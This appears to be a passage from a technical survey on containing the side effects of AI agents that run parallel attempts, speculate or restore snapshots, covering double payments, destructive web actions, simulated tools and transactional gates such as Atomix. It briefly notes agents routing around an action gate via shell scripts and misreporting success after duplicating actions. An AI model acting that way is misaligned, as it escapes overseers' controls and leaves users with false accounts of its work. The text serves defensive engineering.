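A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for tests and builds. In *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller model uses that time to guess what the agent will do next, and the system runs the guess in a private copy-on-write overlay. Later guesses can build on earlier ones. As in Fareed's method, a wrong guess is a losing branch, and more than half of TomasuLLM's guesses are wrong or out of date.

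The system makes a guess's result visible only when the agent actually asks for the same action. Before that, it checks four things:

- The guessed action is the one the agent now wants.
- No file that the guess read has changed since.
- The recorded output is complete and doesn't depend on things like the time of day.
- The changes in the overlay still apply to the current files.

If any check fails, the system discards the overlay and runs the command normally. It also commits results in the order the agent asked for them, even if they finished in a different order.

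The overlay can't contain the effects of an email or a call to a remote service, so TomasuLLM blocks these actions before they run and leaves them for the agent to do at the normal time. It handles restarts of a server shared by several commands the same way, so a test that uses the server has to wait until the agent has restarted it.

Yu and colleagues found that tasks finished 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on average across three benchmarks. They examined 4,010 checks and found no case where the system wrongly accepted a result. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, including two network requests that would do harm if repeated, and the system caught them all. Guessing added nearly as much GPU time per session as the agent itself used.

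When TomasuLLM blocks an action, it loses only the head start, because the agent carries out the action itself later. In best-of-n, nothing else carries out a blocked action for an attempt, so the attempt needs something like Atomix's stand-in reply to continue.

### When the restored agent pays again

A snapshot doesn't contain every effect of an agent's actions, and restoring one can cause new effects because it rewinds the agent's memory along with its files. Agent frameworks restore snapshots after crashes, and tree search restores them whenever it backtracks.

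*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number, pays, and then contacts another service to confirm the receipt. A faulty reply from that service crashes the agent. The framework restores a snapshot from just before the payment, so the agent has no record of having paid and pays again.

The bank in this example uses the reference number as an idempotency key, so it ignores a second transfer with the same number. But the agent made up the first number after the snapshot, so the restored agent makes up a different one, and Bob receives $1,000. Each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

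The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and an open model, Qwen3-32B, running in Claude Code. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The tests forced a crash at the worst moment, so they don't measure how often double payments would happen in normal use.

Saving the reference number before the snapshot would help but not fully solve the problem. An ordinary program sends the same request when it retries, but a language model writes the request again and may change the wording or some detail, even at settings meant to make its output repeatable. A service that compares requests may then treat the second as new.

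Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, looked for such forgotten effects in 1,735 ordinary benchmark runs across five agent frameworks. They found them in only 2.3% of runs, mainly because few of the tasks did anything lasting outside the machine. They then built 96 workflows that did, such as payments and messages, and made each one fail between carrying out the action and saving the record of it:

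- When the workflow acted first and saved afterwards, 90 of the 96 went wrong on recovery. The saved state didn't include the action, so the agent was free to repeat it.
- When it saved first and acted afterwards, 93 went wrong. The saved state listed an action that had never happened, so the agent could skip it.

Changing the order therefore replaces one error with another. More frequent snapshots wouldn't remove the gap either, since a failure can still occur between the two steps.

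Developers can't safely assume that their framework prevents this. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compared what several frameworks promise about finished work after a restart. The documentation for LlamaIndex Workflows tells developers to make earlier steps safe to repeat. CrewAI's documentation says that finished work doesn't run again, but in Khan's tests, CrewAI repeated finished steps that had outside effects.

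Khan also tested a case close to best-of-n, in which several processes resume from one saved run that is waiting for a person's approval. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action, so one approval for a payment could produce one payment per process. Khan's fix is to mark the approval as used in a store they all share before any of them continues, so that one process proceeds and the system refuses the others.

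Zheng and colleagues propose a more general defence, ACRFence, which would keep a log of irreversible actions outside the snapshot. After a restore, a second model would compare each new action with the log. If the restored agent tried to pay Bob again, it would receive the bank's original reply and no money would move. If it tried to pay someone else, ACRFence would block the payment until the agent or its operator explicitly started a new branch. The researchers haven't built ACRFence, and they note that the second model could misjudge an action or be deliberately tricked.

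Returning the old reply to a rival branch carries the same risk as sharing an idempotency key between branches. If the first branch loses and the system cancels its room hold, the second branch's plan relies on a room that is no longer held.

Restoring a snapshot can also destroy the information needed to clean up. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that creates a password-like credential for a cloud service and crashes before recording its identifier. The restored agent creates another, and the first stays active but untracked. Similarly, a losing branch's transcript may hold the only copy of the confirmation number for a room hold. If the system deletes the transcript before cancelling the hold, it can no longer release the room.

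*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the history of earlier branches separate from the state it restores. After a rollback, the agent's software receives a description of the restored state and of what happened the last time a branch continued from it. For the remote services it supports, Planarian also records how to reverse each change. Guo and colleagues show why this is needed with the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the corrections in place.

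## Searching and rehearsing on live services

Snapshots don't work for a live service such as the hotel's booking site, because the agent's operator can't copy or restore it. To compare several actions on such a site, the agent must either perform each one and then undo it, or learn what each would do without performing it.

### Resetting and replaying

The tree search that Koh and colleagues published in 2024 recorded the actions that led to each page. To return to a page, it reset the whole site to its original state and repeated those actions. The browser's back button would have been simpler, but it can lose the scroll position and any text typed into a form.

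This kind of search works on a benchmark because the site is a private copy that always responds the same way, and a reset erases every order and post. But it is slow. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) timed the method at about 750 seconds per task on the benchmark's classified-ads site, against 68 seconds for an agent that didn't search.

Customers can't reset a real shop, so an agent repeats the side effects along its path every time it replays it. Suppose the agent has put a hold on a hotel room and wants to compare five options on the next page. It can try one option straight away, but it has to replay the path before each of the other four, so the hotel ends up with five holds. The replay may not lead to the same page, since the site now has fewer free rooms.

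Koh and colleagues warned that real deployments would have to keep the search from taking destructive actions, which change a site irreversibly, such as placing an order. They suggested using a classifier to predict which actions are destructive, hand-writing rules that put certain pages off limits, or letting the agent simulate its actions in a model of the website.

They also considered tree search safer than best-of-n, because a program can check each step of a search, whereas a best-of-n attempt has to finish before it can be scored. That overstates the difference, since a best-of-n system could filter each attempt's actions too. Tree search did score better on a sample of 200 tasks, reaching 37%, while picking the best of several complete runs levelled off at about 30% after seven runs.

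Keeping the search away from every destructive action creates another problem. An agent that can never submit an order can't buy anything.

### How WebOperator searches

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) lets the search perform destructive actions but treats each one as a point of no return. It distinguishes a page's temporary state, such as scroll position or a half-filled form, from persistent state, such as cookies and data on the site's servers. Any action that changes persistent state counts as destructive, even if it only adds something.

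On the hotel's site, the search would run like this:

1. A language model proposes up to three next actions. The program rejects any that can't work, such as a click on a disabled button, and merges duplicates.
2. The model scores each proposal against a checklist of milestones for the task before the program performs any of them, unlike in Koh and colleagues' search.
3. The program guesses which proposals are destructive. If the user isn't logged in, it assumes that none are. Otherwise it flags clicks on buttons, except those with labels such as "back", "search" or "export", and text entries that end with the Enter key. It never flags links.
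4. It generally performs safe actions first and keeps the destructive ones waiting. When the queue gets too long, it drops all the destructive actions except the one with the highest score.
5. To return to an earlier page, it opens a second browser tab, jumps to the nearest page that has its own stable address, and repeats only the scrolling and typing needed from there. If a page no longer matches the stored version, it closes the tab and tries something else.
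6. After each action, it checks what the browser sent. Web requests come in several types: GET normally fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE usually change something on the server. If the action triggered any of those four, the program treats it as destructive.
7. After a destructive action, the program empties the queue, marks all earlier pages as unreachable, and makes the current page the new root of the search.

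The new root is necessary because the earlier pages are out of date. Once the agent has put a hold on the last double room, the site no longer lists it as free, and a branch that continued from the stored page would plan to use a room it can't book.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' search with the same model. Better handling of destructive actions explains only part of that gap. On a subset of 155 tasks, Dihan and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time:

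| Version | Tasks completed (of 155) |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, one action at a time | 74 |
| Better and more varied proposals | 85 |
| Plain tree search added | 80 |
| Destructive actions handled, faster backtracking | 80 |
| Safe actions chosen first | 91 |
| Backtracking tested in a second tab | 93 |

Plain tree search made the agent worse. Handling destructive actions and speeding up backtracking left the total number of successes unchanged, with four more on the forum site and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so its losses must come from the faster backtracking or from chance. The largest gain came from the rule for choosing the next action, which postpones destructive actions and also changes when the agent stops.

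These scores count completed tasks, not unwanted changes made during the search. Dihan and colleagues also tested WebOperator on real websites, where it succeeded on 63.6% of 129 tasks, against 48.8% for the earlier agent AgentOccam. But most of those tasks involved looking things up on sites such as Wolfram Alpha, Google Search and ArXiv. Only one was on Amazon and two were on Booking, so the result is little evidence of how WebOperator handles purchases and reservations.

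### Wrong guesses and dead ends

The network check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the program had flagged in advance. A false alarm only delays a safe action, but if the program fails to flag a destructive action, it may perform that action while it is still exploring.

The rule for users who aren't logged in could cause such misses. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went through a public form with no login, so the rule would have classed it as safe. The network check would probably have detected the submission, but only after the police had received it.

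The network check can also be wrong. Some sites make changes in response to a GET request, as when a link in an email unsubscribes the reader, and many use POST for ordinary searches. Dihan and colleagues call the second-tab test a reliable backup when the guess fails. The test stops the search from continuing on wrong assumptions about the site's state, but it can't withdraw a form the agent has already submitted.

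A trained classifier might judge which actions are risky better than a short list of rules. For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) had people label 4,939 actions on 193 real websites as safe, low risk (such as adding an item to a cart) or high risk (such as scheduling a test drive or sending an email). The leading models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the right label less than 60% of the time and caught less than 60% of the high-risk actions. A small model trained on the labels reached 80% accuracy and caught 76% of high-risk actions.

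Newer models may do better, but a search would need a far higher detection rate. If a classifier misses 24% of high-risk actions and its errors are independent, a search that considers three such actions has a 56% chance of letting at least one through. Even the people who labelled the actions couldn't always judge the risk from the page. They sometimes had to perform an action to find out, and the labelling software let them correct the label afterwards.

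Even when the search correctly identifies an action as destructive, it may perform the action and then find that it chose the wrong branch. Suppose it pays for a non-refundable room and then discovers that no train runs that evening. The payment is now part of the root, so the search can only continue from there, perhaps by paying for another room elsewhere. Dihan and colleagues list such dead ends among the reasons for WebOperator's failures.

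WebOperator still leaves fewer unwanted changes on a site than best-of-n would, because it makes all its lasting changes along a single path. The only unwanted changes come from mistaken steps on that path.

### Asking the service first

Some services let a customer rehearse an action, so branches can compare plans without carrying them out. Only the chosen branch then has to act for real.

| Rehearsal | What the agent learns | What stays untested |
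|---|---|---|
| Price quote | The price and availability at that moment | Whether the payment will go through, and whether the offer will last |
| Dry run | Whether the service would accept the request, and what it would change | Checks that the service makes only when it acts, and how other people will react |
| Payment test mode | Whether the software sends valid requests and can cope with a declined card | The real customer's card, the real price and the real stock |
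| Plan before applying | A list of proposed changes | Details that exist only afterwards, and whether the provider will refuse |

Rehearsals also keep attempts from interfering with each other. At the hotel with three rooms left, ten branches can ask for quotes and all three rooms stay available to other guests, though the site still has to answer every request.

A small mistake can make an agent perform an action it meant to rehearse. If a service ignores fields it doesn't recognise, an agent that misspells the dry-run option will perform the action. Payment companies commonly issue separate keys for test mode and live mode, and an agent that uses the live key by mistake will charge a real card. Developers can prevent this by giving the branches only the test key.

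Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and databases from a written description, makes rehearsal part of normal use. The command `terraform plan` lists the changes Terraform would make, and `terraform apply` carries them out. A user can save a plan to a file and have Terraform apply exactly that plan later. Some values are unknown until the plan is applied. In one of HashiCorp's examples, the plan shows a new resource's identifier as "(known after apply)". If a branch's next step needs that identifier, the branch can't rehearse any further.

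### When a rehearsal goes out of date

Someone else may book the last room between the rehearsal and the real booking. If attempts take 15 minutes, as in Behavior Judge, a quote from the first minute is about 15 minutes old by the time a judge picks the winning attempt.

HCP Terraform, the hosted version of Terraform, deals with this by rejecting stale plans. According to HashiCorp's documentation page *modes and options*, it can prepare a saved plan while other runs are in progress, and it applies the plan only after someone confirms it. If another run changes the recorded state of the system first, HCP Terraform discards the plan automatically. Several branches could therefore each prepare a plan, and applying the winner's would invalidate the rest, much as a commit in BranchFS invalidates sibling branches. The check relies on Terraform's own records, so it could miss a change that someone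 makes by hand at the cloud provider.

For services without this protection, an agent can look again just before it acts. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) includes this among three rules for checking the record of an agent's calls: every write must follow a read of the state it changes, a destructive call needs the user's confirmation first, and the agent must not repeat a write that isn't safe to repeat. A fresh read shortens the gap between looking and acting, but another customer can still get in between. To close the gap, the service has to either make the check itself, for example by accepting a booking only if the price is still the one the agent saw, or offer a reservation that expires, which makes the room unavailable to other guests for a while.

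Rehearsals can be fairly unreliable and still be worthwhile. In the trip example with $5 of residue per discarded attempt, six real attempts are worth $62.6. Six rehearsals followed by one booking are worth $88.2 if the winning plan always goes through. If the plan sometimes falls through and leaves the traveller with nothing, rehearsing is still better as long as that happens less than about 29% of the time.

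### Tools simulated by a language model

Many services offer no way to rehearse an action. A developer can then have a language model simulate the service. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that does this using only a tool's description.

When the agent calls a simulated tool, Gecko checks the request. Fixed rules catch problems such as missing fields, and a language model looks for errors of meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expects its stock symbol. If the request passes, a language model writes a reply in the real tool's format and updates a running record of what has changed, such as the number of apples in a shopping cart. When the agent has finished, a judge model compares the record with the user's goal. If the plan failed, the agent receives the reasons and tries again from the same starting state, up to three times. An agent with the real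 tools then does the task once, guided by the successful plan.

Simulated replies were nearly as useful to the judge as real ones. The judge accepted 96.7% of successful solutions with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. In both cases it rejected 87.5% of failed solutions, so about one in eight would pass. The check on requests was weaker, catching every error of form but only 63% to 71% of errors of meaning.

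Zhang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-n on a set of airline customer-service tasks, using GPT-5 mini:

| Method | Success rate | Real tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 57.0% | 6.7 |
| Best of three | 58.5% | 13.8 |
| Rehearsal in Gecko, then one real attempt | 65.0% | 7.8 |

The rehearsed agent succeeded more often than best-of-three and made just over half as many real calls. The gain was smaller for a stronger model, GPT-5.5, which improved from 85.5% to 87.9% across airline and retail tasks.

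A language model can't reliably predict which flights have free seats, and Zhang and colleagues name airline reservations as a case where simulated results may differ from real ones. In their customer-service tests, they therefore let the agent query the benchmark's real databases and simulated only the tools that change something. Six of the 12 airline tools were read-only. On a live service, this split works only if someone has established which tools are read-only, and many tools have no usable label.

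When no simulated plan succeeds, Gecko's method drops the guidance and lets the agent attempt the task anyway. That makes sense on a benchmark, where failure does no harm. On a live service, a system meant to avoid leftover side effects could instead stop or ask the user, since three failed rehearsals suggest that the task may be impossible.

An agent haggling over a car can practise its wording on a simulated seller, but it can't find out the real seller's lowest price that way.

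### Predicting the next page

WebDreamer (Gu et al., 2024) applies the same idea to websites. Before each step, one model proposes several actions and removes the irrelevant ones. A model then briefly describes how each action would change the page, and a model with a separate prompt scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). WebDreamer averages several scores per action, performs the action with the highest average, and repeats the process on the real page that results.

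On 233 tasks on copied websites, an agent that chose one action at a time succeeded 17.6% of the time, compared with 23.6% for WebDreamer with GPT-4o and 26.2% for tree search with real clicks. On the classified-ads site, WebDreamer took 4.1 steps per task on average and tree search took 9.9. WebDreamer can also be used on real websites, where tree search can't, and it raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks there.

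WebDreamer worked best when it simulated only one step ahead. When it simulated two or three, the model tended to generate convenient next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every path began to look promising. With one-step prediction, the agent can foresee that a button leads to the payment page, but not that the hotel will turn out to be unsuitable three pages later. The agent performs each chosen action on the live site, so a wrong prediction can still lead to a purchase.

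*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes WebEvolver and R-WoM, which both build on this approach. WebEvolver develops the predicting model together with the agent, and R-WoM looks up outside knowledge to correct the model's outdated or invented information about websites.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) measures how accurate such predictions are. A model describes the page that an action will lead to. A judge then sees only that description and two real pages, one from the action itself and one from a different action on the same starting page, and has to pick the right one. With GPT-4o's descriptions, the judge was right 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. It was right 74.5% of the time with descriptions from WebDreamer's small trained model, and 80.8% with those from a newer model trained specifically for this test.

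GPT-4o's result is puzzling because the same model's predictions helped WebDreamer. Perhaps a vague description can still help an agent rank its options, even if it doesn't identify the exact page. Better predictions seem to help. When GPT-4o chose among five proposed actions at each step, it completed 21.8% of tasks on a WebArena subset, compared with 28.5% when it also had the newer model's predictions.

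An accurate prediction can still leave out what the agent needs to know before acting. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts that a software update will install but doesn't mention that it comes from an unverified source. People judged 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten open models to be plausible. But in cases where the agent should have stopped or asked, the models' predictions included only 23% to 38% of the decisive evidence. Similarly, a model could correctly predict that the traveller's booking will succeed but not mention that the room is non-refundable.

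Training a model to report the evidence doesn't necessarily improve its decisions. After this training, one version of Llama recovered 88% of the evidence, up from 23%. But the share of cases in which it correctly chose to ask the user first fell from 74% to less than 1%, because it blocked nearly all of those actions instead. Hu and colleagues restored much of the lost judgement by adjusting how the software turned the model's scores into a decision, but errors remained when cases differed only in what the user had authorised. A branch that relies on such a model might correctly predict that the hotel will charge the card but be wrong about whether the traveller has agreed to pay.

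## Holding irreversible actions back until a winner is chosen

A branch can check a room's price before booking it. It can't test an email to the front desk without sending it, but it can delay the email. Atomix, software by Mohammadi and colleagues, applies Gray's rule for real actions to competing branches, so an email goes out only after its branch has been chosen.

### From a queued email to a commit

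Atomix treats each branch as a transaction. Every tool call first passes through the tool's adapter, which lists the resources the tool touches and the class of its effects. Atomix places a room hold immediately and returns the hotel's real confirmation, but it queues an email to the hotel for later.

The controller (the program that starts the branches and picks the winner) seals a branch once it has finished and none of its calls is still running. If a sealed branch tries to read or change anything more, Atomix aborts it. Without the seal, a slow background call could queue a second email after a judge had approved a plan with only one.

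The controller commits the branch it has chosen and aborts the others. But calls from other branches may still be on their way to the same hotel, so Atomix also waits until earlier work on everything the winner touched is over. It numbers all calls in one rising sequence of "epochs", and the highest number in transaction T is e(T). For each resource r, such as the hotel's bookings, Atomix keeps a number called the frontier. The controller may raise frontier(r) to e only after every transaction that touched r and has an epoch below e has committed or aborted. If R(T) is the set of resources that T read or may change, T can commit only when

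frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

The rule applies to each resource separately, so a slow job at one hotel doesn't delay a booking at another.

In the trip example, suppose the four branches have epochs 1 to 4:

1. Each branch holds a room and writes its email. The hotel now has four holds, and Atomix has four queued emails.
2. The controller seals the branches, and the judge picks the third.
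3. The controller aborts branches one, two and four. Atomix deletes their emails and cancels their holds.
4. The controller raises the hotel's frontier to 3. Since e(T) is also 3, the third branch meets the rule.
5. Atomix checks that no other transaction has committed a change to anything the third branch read. It then sends the branch's email and lets its hold stand.

The hotel ends up with one email and one hold, but it had four holds while the branches were running. Mohammadi and colleagues accept the extra holds so that Atomix can work with unmodified services. The check in the last step also misses changes made outside Atomix, so the third branch commits even if a stranger has just taken the last seat on the evening train.

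### Five hundred emails that should not go out

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate on a workflow that sends emails to a real mail server. In 500 trials, the gate should have stopped the email for one of five reasons, each tested 100 times: a failed tool, a branch that lost the selection, an outdated read, a veto by a final check, or a timeout. In another 500 trials, nothing went wrong and the email should have gone out.

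| Method | Unwanted emails sent (of 500) |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Atomix with the email tool mislabelled | 300 |
| Restoring a saved state and replaying | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel, written for the email tool | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method compared sent all 500 wanted emails, so Atomix didn't reach zero unwanted emails by blocking everything. That zero is unsurprising, because software that never calls the mail server can't send an email. Try-confirm-cancel, in which a service first reserves something and then confirms or cancels it, did just as well but needed about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

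A second test is closer to best-of-n. The researchers ran 2, 4, 8 or 16 competing branches, 200 times for each number, and counted the losers' changes that remained in memory, files, a database and a mailbox. Atomix left none. Three other methods protected only the database, which is how developers often set them up. Each left one email in the mailbox for every losing branch, for totals of 200, 600, 1,400 and 3,000. Atomix's own overhead was about a tenth of a millisecond with two branches and one millisecond with 16.

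Mohammadi and colleagues also made tool calls fail at random in a customer-service benchmark, and counted a task as a success only if it left no duplicates or residue. With 30% of calls failing, an agent using Atomix succeeded on 17 of 30 tasks. Restoring a saved state and replaying succeeded on 16, and the other methods on two at most. In a larger comparison with 10% of calls failing, Atomix succeeded in 67 of 114 runs and replaying in 61. Both comparisons are statistical ties between Atomix and replaying, so Atomix is no better at finishing tasks after failures. Its advantage is that it doesn't send the email again, whereas replaying did after tool failures and timeouts.

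### What Atomix has to trust

These guarantees depend on the adapters and the controller being correct. To find out how much, Mohammadi and colleagues introduced one mistake at a time and ran 200 trials with each:

| Mistake | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| An adapter lists more resources than the tool touches | No errors, though work may wait unnecessarily |
| An adapter lists too few resources | 66 conflicting changes |
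| An adapter gives the wrong class of effect | 17 irreversible actions leaked |
| An adapter lacks a way to undo an action | 35 leaks |
| The controller raises a frontier too early | 200 commits out of order |
| The controller never raises it | All 200 transactions blocked |

Only the first and last mistakes are safe. A hung branch can have the same effect as the last mistake, because the winner's email may have to wait until the controller gives up on that branch.

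Every call also has to go through an adapter. An agent with a command line could send an email with a short script, and Atomix would handle the script as an ordinary shell command. An agent might do this if it treats a queued email as an obstacle, since Anthropic found that Claude tends to work around obstacles. Holding actions back therefore works best when the agent's machine has no other way to reach the outside world.

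Atomix also does not check whether an action makes sense. In 22 trials with an invalid change, it committed the change every time, but it never did so when a separate check was attached just before the commit.

### Why a likely winner should wait too

Letting a branch send its email early because it is far ahead may be unsafe. *SPECMEM* tested a similar idea in its simulation of drafted tool calls. Each draft copied the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user now meant a different recipient or file. Running risky drafts only when the software's confidence was above 0.7 reduced wrong irreversible actions from 124 to 40, but some of those 40 were of the most serious kind. Only holding back every tool not declared safe prevented them all.

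Confidence is a poor guide to whether an irreversible action can be released early, because a wrong draft can look almost exactly like a right one. In replays of real model output, some wrong drafts had a similarity score of 0.9995 out of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 would have let through 33% to 60% of wrong drafts. A judge that compares unfinished branches could make the same mistake. Even if it were right 95% of the time, one in 20 emails sent early would come from a losing branch.

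*SPECMEM* also argues that an action can be unsafe even if repeating it has no further effect. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file is still a loss. This narrows Fareed's admissibility rule, which allows an action to run early if a second run overwrites the first. Overwriting protects the user only if both runs change the same record.

### Guessing the next step

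*Speculative Actions*, presented by Ye, Ahuja and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a system that saves time by starting work it may discard, much like TomasuLLM. A fast model guesses what a slow one will decide. In chess games between models, three guesses per turn included the opponent's actual move 54.7% of the time and shortened the games by 19.5%. In customer service, the system guessed between 22% and 38% of the tool calls correctly.

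Guessing ahead assumes that wrong guesses have no visible effects outside, or that the system can roll them back. Ye and colleagues therefore warn against doing it with actions such as placing orders. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) likewise excludes irreversible writes. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) describes an agent that investigates several tools in separate branches, which may use only tools that change nothing. The paper leaves support for actions such as placing an order to future work.

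Guessing a step is easier than choosing among finished attempts, because the slow model's decision soon shows whether the guess was right. Best-of-n has no such decision to check against, and a judge ranking complete plans rejects good ones when others are slightly better.

### Releasing an action exactly once

After the controller picks a winner, it still has to send the email over a network that can fail. If the mail service doesn't answer, retrying may send the email twice, and giving up may mean it is never sent, as with the unanswered invoice payment.

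Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on this problem in simulated services, with 25,930 runs across nine models. When the first request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models nearly always checked before retrying, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, checking showed nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Li proves that checking cannot guarantee exactly one action unless the sender knows how long a request may take to arrive.

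An idempotency key prevents duplicates, even if the first request arrives late. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. But many services don't accept keys, and neither did the email tool in Li's original set-up, which was modelled on real services. Agents' own reports are also unreliable, since they reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. A controller that releases a winner's email should therefore keep its own record of each release. *Cordon* (2026), a system that also queues outside actions until a transaction commits, records whether each action is pending, released, aborted or recovered by hand.

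### One key for all the branches

If all the branches send a request with the same idempotency key, the service carries it out once, but developers usually design keys to differ between branches. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its content and the approximate time, so four branches with separate identifiers get four keys. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes keys computed from chosen input fields. If those fields are the same in every branch, the first branch's request takes effect, and branches that send theirs within the next 24 hours receive a copy of its result.

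A shared key works best for information that the agent has to pay for. Buying the $6 hotel report four times cost $24 for a gain of $11. With a shared key, the operator pays $6 once, all four branches read the report, and the net gain is about $5. If the seller doesn't accept keys, the operator's own software can buy one copy and give it to every branch.

Sharing one idempotency key across branches works badly when their requests differ. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, forbids reusing a key with different content and recommends that the service reply with an error. The payment company Stripe applies the same rule by comparing each request's details with those of the original (*Idempotent requests*). If one branch books a double room and another books a twin with the same key, the second gets an error. Four branches will hardly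 ever write identical emails. A key that ignores the wording would let only the fastest branch's email through, and that email may give a different arrival time from the winning plan.

Even identical requests can conflict if they arrive together. Jena and colleagues recommend that a service return a conflict error when a request repeats one it is still processing. Parallel branches are much more likely to trigger this error than a single agent retrying after a timeout. A branch that doesn't recognise the error may conclude that the room is unavailable and plan around it.

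### Reservations that expire

Some services offer an option between acting and waiting. Duffel's *Holding Orders and Paying Later* explains how to reserve certain flights without paying immediately. If the customer doesn't pay by a stated time, the seats become available to others again. Duffel advises checking the latest price before paying, so the hold may not guarantee the price.

A hold needs to last until a winner is chosen, but not much longer. If attempts take 15 minutes, as in Behavior Judge, a ten-minute hold made early in the run expires before the judge can compare them. A 24-hour hold is long enough, but if nobody cancels it, each losing attempt keeps a seat from other travellers for a day.

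The problem grows when every branch makes a reservation. Four branches might hold four seats on one flight for the same passenger, and airlines have rules against this. Air Canada's *CRS Booking and Ticketing Policy* forbids travel agents to make speculative bookings, which include reservations held because the customer is undecided. Branches do something close to this while they wait for a judge. Delta's *Booking Violations* lists charges of $10 for each duplicate flight segment and $15 for each speculative one, plus a $50 administrative fee. A losing branch that duplicates a direct return flight would cost a travel agency $20 before the administrative fee. At $20 per losing attempt, the best number of attempts in the trip example was two.

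An operator can avoid most of this by letting only the controller place holds. When a branch first requests a double room at the hotel, the controller reserves one and gives the confirmation to that branch and to any other that makes the same request. Once a winner is chosen, the controller keeps or cancels the hold. A losing branch can't cancel the winner's room, as it could when branches shared a key and cleaned up separately. Branches that choose different hotels still need separate holds, but no hotel has to set aside four rooms for one guest.

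### Working from a stand-in reply

Staging an action limits what a branch can learn. A real mail server might reject the address, or a receptionist might reply that the desk closes at ten, but the branch sees only a notice that the email is queued. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a similar queue for travel bookings. It treats a queued action as only an intention, and the service's response becomes part of the record only after the software has observed it.

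An agent may not keep to this distinction. It could write in the itinerary that the hotel knows about the late arrival before the hotel has been told. Li's strongest models handled lost replies well because they checked what had happened before retrying, but a model that checks the Sent folder after queuing an email will find nothing there and may queue a second one. If the branch won, both emails would go out unless the adapter gave them the same idempotency key. The tools that let an agent check its work should therefore also show what is in the queue.

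When an action is held back, later steps may lack information they need. A branch that has queued a ticket payment has no ticket number to put in its email to the hotel. The controller could fill in the number at release if the email has a marked space for it. That works for a number or a date, but not for a reply that could change the plan. If the hotel answers that it can't admit guests after ten, the branch should have booked somewhere else.

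### Judging a plan before its last step

The selector has to judge each attempt before its most important step has happened. A test that looks for a reservation in the airline's database would fail every branch, because no reservation exists before release. An attempt that stopped at a queued payment also has no confirmation page in its last screenshot, so it would look unfinished to Behavior Judge next to an attempt that had got past the gate and paid.

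Staging therefore needs a selector that reads the queue. The selector or a person can then check the exact wording of an email or the amount of a payment before it goes out. In *Cordon*, an action that needs the user's approval stays in the queue until the user decides.

A release can still fail, for example because the card is declined or the price has risen. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a good plan worth $100, and one release in five fails. Four attempts then have an expected value of $60.8 if the controller tries only the winner, and $66.6 if it keeps the other branches' queues and tries the next good plan whenever a release fails. This assumes that failures are independent, so trying another plan wouldn't help if the bank declines the card everywhere. Falling back is also harder if only some of the winner's queued actions have gone through.

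### Negotiations

The car buyer can't hold back an opening offer until the negotiation is over, but branches can compete within each round. Four branches each draft an offer, the judge picks one, and the controller sends it. When the seller replies, four new branches start from the actual reply and draft the next message, so the seller receives one message per round from one consistent buyer.

Atomix allows this, since a transaction can cover a single phase of the work instead of a whole attempt. But choosing at each step may help less than choosing among finished attempts, which was the result in the GAIA test. A judge also can't easily tell a good opening offer from a bad one before the seller has responded.

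The method also can't show what would have happened after a different offer, because once the seller has seen €9,000, no branch can test €8,000 as a first offer. For a task that consists mainly of such exchanges, the operator effectively has one attempt, though its steps are better chosen.

Paid information raises a milder version of the problem. Branches that need the same report can share one purchase. If each needs a report on a different hotel, the operator has to pay for every report or decide in advance which are worth buying.

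### When a label lets an action out

The gate stops only the actions it recognises. When the email tool was mislabelled in Atomix, every losing branch sent its email, as it would have without a gate.

How well the gate works depends heavily on how it treats tools without useful labels. Yao and colleagues examined tools from 1,000 MCP servers, counting a tool as destructive if it could send messages, move money, run arbitrary commands, or permanently delete or overwrite data. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a confirmation step nor a label marking them as destructive, though the margin of error is wide (43% to 88%). A gate that held back only tools labeled destructive would let most destructive tools through.

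The opposite rule is to hold back every tool that doesn't declare itself safe. Yao and colleagues calculated that if agent programs used this rule to decide when to ask the user, about 5% of the destructive tools in their main sample would still run without approval, because their makers had marked them read-only or non-destructive. Adding the tools that their automated search had missed raised the figure to at least 11%. Some makers may have labeled their tools honestly, since MCP's hint lets the maker of an email tool call it non-destructive.

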